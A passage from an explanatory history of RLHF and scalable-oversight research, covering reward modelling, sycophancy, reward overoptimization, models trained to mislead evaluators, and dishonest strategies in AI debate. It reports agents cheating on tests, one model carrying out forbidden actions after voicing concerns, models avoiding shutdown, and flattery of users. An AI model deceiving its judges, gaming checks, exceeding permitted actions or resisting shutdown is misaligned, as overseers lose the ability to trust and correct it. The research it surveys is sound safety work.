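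The user also has to divide the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies other books, nothing discourages the writing agent from copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

They describe five challenges for reward modelling, which apply whether or not the user has assistants.

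| Challenge | What could go wrong | One suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Teaching the reward model takes more judgements than anyone can afford | Use existing writing and video as evidence of what people want |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model gives poor predictions in unfamiliar situations | Detect these situations and ask a person |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits errors in the reward model or interferes with how it works | Keep collecting feedback during training |
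| Unacceptable outcomes | The agent does serious harm before feedback can correct it | Block certain actions completely |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the agent fails to learn the behaviour it calls for | Adjust the reward to the agent's weaknesses |

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" suggested that an agent's ability to exploit its reward model might be the approach's greatest weakness. Assistants could help the user notice such exploits, but each assistant has also learned from a reward model and may exploit that model too.

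Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate. Suppose an assistant often describes weak endings as satisfying. The user then rewards novels with weak endings, and the writing agent learns to produce them. If this agent later helps to evaluate a screenwriting agent, it may pass on the same fault. As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and has fewer chances to notice errors. Training several assistants separately, or training some to look for the others' mistakes, might allow the process to correct itself. If researchers could show that errors stay within a limit, they could argue that each trustworthy agent helps to produce another.

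Leike and colleagues cite early studies of human trainers, by Thomaz and Breazeal and by MacGlashan and colleagues, as evidence that people are generally poor at training agents by giving numerical rewards directly. They thought algorithms should eventually learn how people give feedback, but an algorithm can't learn this from feedback it doesn't yet know how to interpret, so they suggested starting with comparisons and demonstrations. They also considered TAMER and COACH, whose short-sighted agents have less reason to pursue harmful long-term plans. But they objected that the trainer has to foresee the long-term effects of each action, which limits what such agents can achieve.

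### How the proposals differ

| | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers train | One agent, to imitate a person working with copies of it | Two debaters, to win over a judge | A series of agents, to score well on reward models |
| What the person does | Divides questions and combines answers | Decides who won | Evaluates results with help from earlier agents |
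| What must be true | A person with several copies does better than one copy | Lies are harder to defend than to expose | Models can learn the user's intentions, and evaluating is easier than producing |

The proposals overlap considerably. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses learned rewards instead of imitation. Irving and colleagues argue that debate and amplification should be similarly powerful in theory, because repeatedly dividing a problem, like debate, can solve any problem in PSPACE.

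The differences between debate and amplification matter more in practice. If there are 1,000 possible holiday destinations, a debater only has to name one that is better than the opponent's choice. A person using amplification might keep dividing the list in half, which takes about ten levels. But the debater finds a destination by searching for whatever will persuade the judge, so debate is more likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Basic amplification avoids this because the agent only imitates. However, Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to need a reward model as well, which would bring back the risk of reward hacking.

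### Five tests of whether a proposal has been realised

A chatbot that criticises another chatbot's answer uses part of each of the three ideas, but that doesn't mean anyone has carried out the proposals. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes scalable oversight methods as promising directions that may not yet be in general use. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among methods that researchers had not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Five tests distinguish what it can mean for a proposal to be "realised".

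| Test | Evidence that would pass | Evidence that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ran the protocol as specified | Assistants trained with reward models help people train a more capable agent | A model comments on an answer, but nobody uses the comments to train another agent |
| It trained a model | Verdicts from debates change how the debaters behave | Existing models debate, and researchers only record who wins |
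| It helped where the judge alone fails | A judge becomes more accurate on questions they otherwise get wrong | A judge confirms answers they could already check |
| Developers use it in production | A company uses the protocol to train or supervise a released system | A company tests it in a research project |
| Its errors don't grow | Independent checks find stable or falling error rates over several rounds | One round works well |

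The training test matters because many debate experiments have used models that were already trained. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) explains that earlier studies mostly compared judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after "consultancy", in which one AI argues for a randomly assigned answer. Such experiments can show that debate helps a judge, but not what agents learn when they are rewarded for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training models with this reward and reports that the main benefit emerged during training.

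Testing whether a protocol helps a weak judge is difficult because someone has to know the right answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposed using tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists and current models can't. Researchers can then see how close non-specialists get to the specialists' answers with the models' help. Irving and colleagues had suggested a simpler substitute, giving the debaters information that the judge can't see. Success there is weaker evidence, since a judge who lacks information may still be able to follow every argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is a recent attempt to help judges who are weaker than the models they reward.

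Testing whether errors grow requires independent checks after each round, because an assistant's mistakes may also affect the judgements researchers would use to detect them. Christiano and colleagues could measure accuracy at every level of their puzzles because a program supplied the correct answers. For a transport system or a novel, researchers would need another source of reliable judgements.

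## 2019 to 2026: RLHF in language models and the fate of the early warnings

All three 2018 proposals needed models that could learn from people's judgements of language. In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Christiano, Irving and Amodei took a first step by moving RLHF from video games to text. Companies later trained chatbots with the same method, so researchers could check two decades of warnings against systems in wide use.

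### From games to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained to continue text. Paid workers read an opening and four possible continuations, and picked the best. The team fitted a reward model to these choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the score

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

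Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's rating. π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving this answer, and ρ(y|x) is the starting model's. The subtracted term is the *drift penalty*, and β sets its strength. With β = 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely has 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, subtracted from its rating. The best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, so it never gives an answer that the starting model could not have given. When the team left the penalty out, a policy rewarded for cheerful text produced strings of disconnected words.

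*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to many kinds of instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

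These teams kept the comparisons, the formula that turns them into rewards, and the practice of starting from demonstrations, which Ibarz and colleagues had tried on Atari games. They dropped the live trainer who watches an agent and reacts within seconds, as well as feedback on each step. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward model rated only the finished text.

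### Whether the work helped safety

Christiano, who led the OpenAI team for part of this period, defended the work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems until they have a working version of the basic solution. Debate and recursive reward modelling use the same parts as RLHF, and RLHF also makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers.

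Critics replied that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of it to RLHF. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues would have had a similar effect, and guessed that his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. The commenter later cited "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved aggressively towards users, as an example of a product without RLHF, though this relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

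The disagreement depends on how much RLHF adds to training on examples. Ouyang and colleagues had measured this on their own prompts and found that in about 73 percent of comparisons, people preferred InstructGPT to the largest model trained only on examples. That is a large difference in quality, but it doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, since ChatGPT was also free and easy to use.

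### Praise and flattery

An early warning counts as a prediction only if it identified the cause of the later failure in advance. Without that test, it is easy to match old findings to new failures in hindsight. For example, Thomaz, Knox and others found that people give learning agents more praise than blame, and chatbots now praise and agree with their users too much. These are different biases, because the earlier finding was about the human trainers rather than the machine. General generosity also has no effect when workers compare answers, because a worker who likes every answer still has to pick one.

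Comparisons do pass on the judge's preferences, including a preference for answers that agree with the judge. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a tendency to agree with the user, called *sycophancy*, in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing records of human comparisons, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and training against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful. These results fit Christiano's warning about training on approval much better than they fit the early findings about praise.

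In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The following month, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Like Cobot's "reward" command, the thumbs-up button lets ordinary users rate one action whenever they feel like it, and nobody knows how to interpret the absence of a rating.

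Sycophancy also has sources other than human comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families, at different stages of training. They separated how far a user's claim moves an answer from how firmly the model held that answer beforehand. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, but it appeared in every version with any later training. That later training begins with example answers, before any comparisons, so the examples may teach part of the habit. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

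Sycophancy is also hard to define. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring it in the literature, and no research on how people perceive the answers. A model that changes its answer after an objection might be flattering the user or giving reasonable weight to what the user knows. The evidence that chatbots defer too much is strong for questions with known answers, but weaker for matters of tone and opinion, where a user may have asked for encouragement.

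### When predicted reward and real quality part

Everitt and colleagues had warned in 2017 that an agent trained on a partly false reward would seek out the places where the reward is false. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on text summarization. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker drift penalties, and asked workers to compare the summaries with ones written by people. The summaries improved at first but got worse with further training, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its ratings were inversely related to the workers' preferences.

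Mapping such curves in detail would require a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against a smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

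They measured the policy's drift by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's answers, and used its square root, d. They also tested a simpler way to exploit a reward model, *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The gold scores followed two formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
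- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β the later losses. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, falls back to its starting level when d is about 7.4, and stays below that level as d increases further. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is always at exactly half the value of d at which the gains have disappeared.

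Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 answers, then checked it on samples of up to 60,000, so its fit to the larger samples was a prediction. Larger reward models had smaller losses. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Larger policies started with better answers and gained less, but their scores peaked at nearly the same distance as those of smaller policies. In this experiment, the drift penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it sooner, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

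The early losses and the late ones probably have different causes. If a reward model's errors are random noise, training selects partly for answers whose scores are too high by chance, so real quality rises more slowly than predicted quality. Random noise alone does not explain the later decline. For example, the longer answers may always have been better among those that people judged. The reward model then learns to reward length, and training pushes the policy towards answers far longer than any that people saw. Stiennon and colleagues had found a bias towards length. When workers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76 percent of the time.

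These curves show how far a reward model departs from the gold model that serves as its judge. Because the gold model is a program, they leave out the errors people make in judging.

Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, without first fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, judging the answers.

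Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely train with a given number of comparisons, M. They proved that in a simplified model the real gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Choosing an answer is then like picking the highest of many random draws, where each additional draw helps less than the one before. If the data are the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the gain by only about 41 percent. If K grows faster than log M, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. The judge was again a large reward model.

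### Feedback that depends on the learner

MacGlashan and colleagues had found that people rate an action against the learner's usual behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty when an early version of their system asked workers to rate texts from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted during training as workers got used to the changing model, and two good workers often used the scale differently, so the team switched to asking workers to choose among several texts. A worker whose standards have risen can still pick the best of four texts. The team was not testing MacGlashan's theory, which makes the agreement more convincing, but it did not publish a controlled measurement of the drift.

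Comparisons don't keep a reward model up to date, however. Christiano and colleagues had seen agents in Pong exploit a reward model that had learned only from early play. Ziegler and colleagues tested the value of fresh feedback on text by comparing reward models trained only on the original model's texts with ones that kept learning from new texts. Fresh feedback made no difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained with fresh feedback about 65 percent of the time, but training runs varied so much that part of the gap could be chance.

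Continuous feedback was also hard to manage. A fault in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time the team identified a careless worker, the reward model had already learned from that person's choices. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected judgements in large batches and retrained between them. The formula of Gao and colleagues suggests why retraining helps. In the example above, a policy that reaches d = 7.4 against one reward model ends up with no gain. If developers retrain the reward model halfway, and it is as good the second time, the final gain is about 2.6. But retraining reduces only the later losses, and doesn't help with the part of the gap that comes from noise.

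### Raters who disagree

Cobot's designers gave each user a separate model because users wanted different things. Ouyang and colleagues instead fitted one reward model to the choices of all their contractors. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and for most comparisons the team had only one person's opinion.

That figure can have two different explanations. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and each worker independently recognises it 84 percent of the time. Two workers then agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73 percent of cases. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 16 percent of workers consistently want the opposite of what the rest want. Two workers picked at random again agree 73 percent of the time. Collecting more judgements corrects for the mistakes in the first case, but in the second it only confirms which answer the majority prefers. Developers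 need several people's opinions on the same pairs and several opinions from the same person to tell the two cases apart.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their model had learned only the tastes of its trainers. They hired other workers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the trainers did. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of workers outside their training data with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for workers in it. So the trainers' tastes were widely shared, at least among people whom the same companies had recruited. The contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and the prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees.

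Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They wrote that a single model can't satisfy everyone, and that following the average worker may be wrong when an answer mainly affects a minority. They suggested models that different groups could adjust to their own preferences. The warning about disagreement was correct, and InstructGPT's designers chose to leave the problem for later.

Agreement can also hide a mistake, because extra feedback can't correct an error that all its sources share, as Everitt and colleagues had pointed out. After 60,000 judgements, Ziegler and colleagues' summarising model still copied whole sentences, in 98 percent of cases for news articles. Workers preferred its summaries of the articles to human-written ones 84 percent of the time. The instructions told them to mark down inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Copying is also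 quick to check, so some workers may have used it as a shortcut for judging accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had similarly led InstructGPT to give vague answers to simple questions, because they had told workers to reward modesty about uncertain facts. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

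### Misled evaluators

The early researchers' most specific warning about approval was that an agent would learn to make bad work look good. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object was an early example. The forum post *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects later versions of this criticism, including the claim that debate and amplification have the same problem because they also reward whatever people find convincing.

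Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the warning directly, using tasks with known answers to compare what people approved with what was correct. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it and decide whether it worked. The researchers paid participants more for correct decisions.

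They trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people who evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, there were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. The researchers had noticed that people usually write a few simple tests of their own, so they used the two easiest tests for each problem as the reward.

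| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved the model's output | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
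| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, where each question had only two answers, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The trained model invented evidence, quoted selectively and built consistent arguments on false premises. The trained programming model wrote less readable code with fewer of the common errors people look for, so its faulty programs often passed the evaluators' own tests.

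Nobody had instructed these models to mislead. A method that detects deliberately planted faults almost perfectly did no better than chance at detecting their misleading answers. This suggests that a detector that works on deception researchers have created themselves may not work on accidental deception.

The experiment was limited by its small models, which had about 7 billion parameters, and by how quickly the evaluators worked. More time, better tools or an opposing debater might have helped them. The programming reward was deliberately narrow, although it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other. Still, the result is close to what Christiano had described years earlier, and the measurements distinguish his explanation from two others. If the models had simply become better, correctness would have risen along with approval. If the evaluators had only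 become more generous, they would have accepted more correct answers too, and their overall error rate need not have grown so much.

### Cheating on tests

Developers now train coding agents partly on tasks that a program can check, so people no longer judge every result. An agent can get a high score by manipulating the check. Ring and Orseau argued in 2011 that an agent able to control its own reward signal would control it, and the MONA experiments later showed this on a small scale in a model that wrote its own tests.

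Current agents sometimes break the rules of their tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside its permitted scope or takes an action that the rules explicitly forbid. None of AISI's prompts told the models to cheat. Another language model read the agents' reasoning and actions and flagged violations. AISI treats its figures as minimum estimates because the monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in the hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

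NIST, the American standards agency, has found a less obvious form of the problem in old test records and calls it *solution contamination*. An agent finds information that the test's designers did not mean it to have, for example while fixing bugs as part of the software test SWE-bench Verified. The agent does not tamper with the scoring program, but its score no longer measures the intended skill.

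Cheating rates are hard to compare between models. People at NIST checked every case of successful cheating that the agency reported, but NIST's search tool may have missed others. The records also came from earlier projects, so different tests may cover different models or different numbers of attempts. NIST therefore presents its figures as a count of what the tool detected rather than as a judgment of any model. A model with a low cheating rate is not necessarily safe, either. AISI warned that a more capable agent may cheat less visibly and do more harm when it succeeds, even if it cheats no more often.

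These findings only partly confirm Ring and Orseau's argument. Their agent maximizes reward and takes control of the signal that delivers it. A coding agent in an evaluation usually receives no reward, because its training is over. It may have learned during training to treat passing the check as the goal, or it may simply pursue the stated task and ignore the restrictions. The published rates measure how often agents break rules, but not why. They also provide little evidence about RLHF itself, since an agent can learn to exploit an automated check without any human feedback.

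### Loops of praise

Knox and Stone's positive circuits, in which far-sighted agents kept circling to collect praise, almost disappeared when RLHF moved to text. Stiennon and colleagues did not have this problem even though they set the discount factor to 1, the value at which all 19 of Knox and Stone's mountain car models had failed. A summary gets one rating, at the end, so writing more doesn't bring a second one, and adding 10 to every rating wouldn't change which summary is best. A model can still write too much if the reward model likes long answers, but the cause is then an error in the rating rather than a loop.

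In a conversation, a chatbot trained on one reply at a time resembles TAMER's short-sighted agent. Training doesn't teach it to give a worse answer now to earn more praise later. This protection depends on how developers divide the task, and they could lose it by dividing it differently.

Agents that work for hours make this a practical question. Suppose a reward model gives a coding agent 0.5 for each reassuring progress report and 2 for finishing the job. An agent that finishes after four reports earns 4, while one that sends 20 reports and never finishes earns 10. With a discount factor near 1, never finishing is the better choice, as it was for Knox and Stone's cars. If developers rate only the finished job, the incentive to keep sending reports disappears, but the agent then has to work out which of its many steps earned the rating. Long tasks bring back positive circuits only if the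 agent collects ratings along the way and can put off the end. Companies whose products earn more when users stay longer have a similar incentive. Ouyang and colleagues mention a customer who wants a model to maximise the time people spend on a platform, which may not be what those people want.

### Failures outside the early warnings

Some problems came from features that the early agents lacked. A robot or game-playing agent usually learned one task, so it had few other skills to lose. GPT-3 could already do many things, and RLHF made it worse at several of them, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of performance in exchange for better behavior an "alignment tax". They wanted to avoid it because it gives developers a reason to use models without the training. They removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original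 training text into the RLHF process, which worked better than strengthening the drift penalty.

RLHF also generalised in ways that were hard to anticipate. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages. It also followed harmful instructions, and produced more offensive text than GPT-3 when people asked for it. It sometimes treated false premises as true, for example by explaining at length why someone might eat socks after meditating.

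The strangest failure came from a code change in which Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty. Reversing only the reward would probably have produced nonsense. With both reversed, the model kept writing fluent English but was trained to get the lowest possible rating. The instructions had told workers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving every worker a way to stop training, like the cord that workers can pull on Toyota's assembly lines.

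Carey's 2017 argument for a reliable off switch had also used a sign error as its example. Carey predicted that a faulty agent would resist correction. This model did not, so the case confirmed only that such errors happen.

### Warnings and outcomes

| Warning | First author | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a partly false reward raises the measured reward while real quality falls | Everitt, 2017 | Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human judges, and Gao and colleagues fitted curves to it | Prediction confirmed |
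| Training on approval produces work that misleads the judge | Christiano, 2014 | Wen and colleagues found more approval, hardly more correct answers and more mistakes by evaluators | Prediction confirmed in small models |
| Training on cheap checks neglects what expensive checks would reveal | Amodei, 2016 | In the same study, faulty programs passed the evaluators' simple tests | Prediction confirmed in one experiment |
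| More feedback can't correct an error that all judges share | Everitt, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 judgements, and their model still copied | Supported |
| A reward model goes out of date as the agent changes | Christiano, 2017 | Fresh feedback improved summaries but made no difference to simple style tasks | Partly confirmed |
| People rate an action against the learner's usual behaviour | MacGlashan, 2017 | Workers' ratings from 1 to 10 drifted as the model changed | Supported for ratings; comparisons mostly avoid it |
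| Merging different people's rewards loses what each of them wants | Shelton, 2000 | InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73 percent of the time, and one reward model covered them all | Correct and unsolved |
| An agent that can control its reward signal will do so | Ring, 2011 | AISI and NIST found agents breaking the rules of tests or using information that the designers did not mean them to have | Partly confirmed; the agents' reasons are unclear |
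| Trainers give more praise than blame | Thomaz, 2006 | Comparisons cancel general generosity; sycophancy has other causes | Resemblance only |
| Agents circle for ever to collect praise | Knox, 2012 | A single rating for each answer leaves no loop to exploit | Did not carry over; could return in long tasks with ratings along the way |
| An agent that learns values from people will influence what they teach it | Armstrong, 2015 | Sycophantic models adopt users' opinions, which doesn't show that they change them | Open |
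| An agent that is wrongly confident about its goal will override correction | Carey, 2017 | Some models avoided shutdown in tests, but clear instructions greatly reduced this in most of them | Open |

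## 2019 to 2026: can a dishonest debater win?

Irving and colleagues proved that a weak judge could settle very hard questions if both debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so researchers have since looked for ways a dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to prevent this. Most of this work is mathematical and keeps the 2018 roles, with Alice defending an answer and Bob attacking it.

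### Losing without a lie

Kovařík and Carey studied a debate in which nobody can lie. Each debater reveals one true fact per turn, and the judge updates correctly on every fact but stops listening after N facts from each side. If the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater can reveal them all, whatever the opponent does. If it depends on N + 1, the wrong answer can win completely.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its cables are sound, and the judge initially thinks each cable is as likely to be broken as sound. An honest debater with ten turns can show that ten cables are sound, but the judge will still think the bridge has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe. The opponent can therefore win by talking about something irrelevant, such as the paint. A debater can also stall by raising a problem that looks serious but has a harmless explanation, because the other side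 must use one or more turns to explain it.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking how much it matters which debater speaks last. If it matters a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the order makes no difference, and the judge's error depends only on how much stronger one side's unused evidence is than the other's.

### Obfuscated arguments

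Longer debates would solve the bridge problem, but not another problem that Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020. They had run debates between people about physics questions and revised the rules several times. For instance, debaters would use a vague word and later choose whichever meaning suited them. They fixed this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know what was said afterward. But they found no fix for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a false step that neither debater can find, although both know that the conclusion is wrong.

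Bob could win the 2018 debate about counting primes because he knew the true count for every range. Suppose Alice now claims that a 617-digit number is prime. A quick test shows Bob that it isn't, but doesn't reveal any factors. Alice divides the numbers that might be its smallest factor into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only because that is so hard. If he guesses each time and Alice keeps dividing the range he picks into equally likely halves, his chance of having picked the false statement in all of the first 20 rounds is about one in a million.

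Alice could use a more general method even if the judge learned to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. She can defend each the same way, so after ten rounds her argument rests on 1,024 statements, of which one is false.

Honest arguments can look just like this. If a judge checks steps at random, every step of an honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step of a dishonest one. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to favour the right side.

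They concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments short enough to search for errors, or ones that still hold despite a few errors. In complexity theory, this reduces the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the verifier can use randomness. They expected iterated amplification to have the same difficulty. They also doubted that debate suits knowledge gained from experience, since an expert may be justifiably confident without a step-by-step argument that a layperson could follow.

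### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided obfuscation by giving up the repeated splitting. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error by going through the steps in turn, so an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

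The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. If a model drafts a contract of several hundred pages, people need to check only a small part of it. The debaters use what they have learned about human judgement to predict what people would say about the rest.

People don't always give the same answer, so a second version of the protocol lets Alice state the probability that a person would approve each step. Bob can dispute her figure, and the judge then tests it by sampling human judgements. This works if small changes in these probabilities can't greatly change the final answer. The number of samples is fixed, but with the constants in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), settling one disputed human judgement takes at least 19 million. Proofs of this kind usually aim to show that a number doesn't grow rather than to make it practical.

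The protocol also assumes that people could judge the whole argument correctly if they checked every step carefully. It requires Alice to write out an argument in steps that people can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought back the splitting but no longer asked Bob to find the error. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each statement is to be true:

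1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice earns a reward in proportion to the gap, provided she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses that amount.
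4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90 percent, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and bets that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero, so her obfuscation no longer helps her.

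A dishonest Bob could give the same figures when all ten subclaims are true. If the conclusion needs all ten, he can deny it completely while being off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim, and an honest Alice would earn little by exposing him. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, in which small doubts about the parts can cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4.

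The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that when Bob's false figures finally come into conflict with the truth, Alice wins back more than she has lost. The guarantee has two parts:

- If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, honesty earns her an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Here d is the depth of the splitting.
- Whatever Alice does, some Bob with moderately more computation can limit her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly.

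The second part holds even for unstable arguments. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true answers as well as false ones, which makes it less useful without making it less safe.

The incentive can be very weak. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, honesty guarantees Alice only 1/256, and answering a fifth of the questions wrongly reduces her maximum by less than a thousandth. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The proof builds Bob's strategy by a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the correct answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find one.

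The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors. The description above follows the July 2026 revision.

### How much checking is unavoidable

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a random subclaim to debate further.

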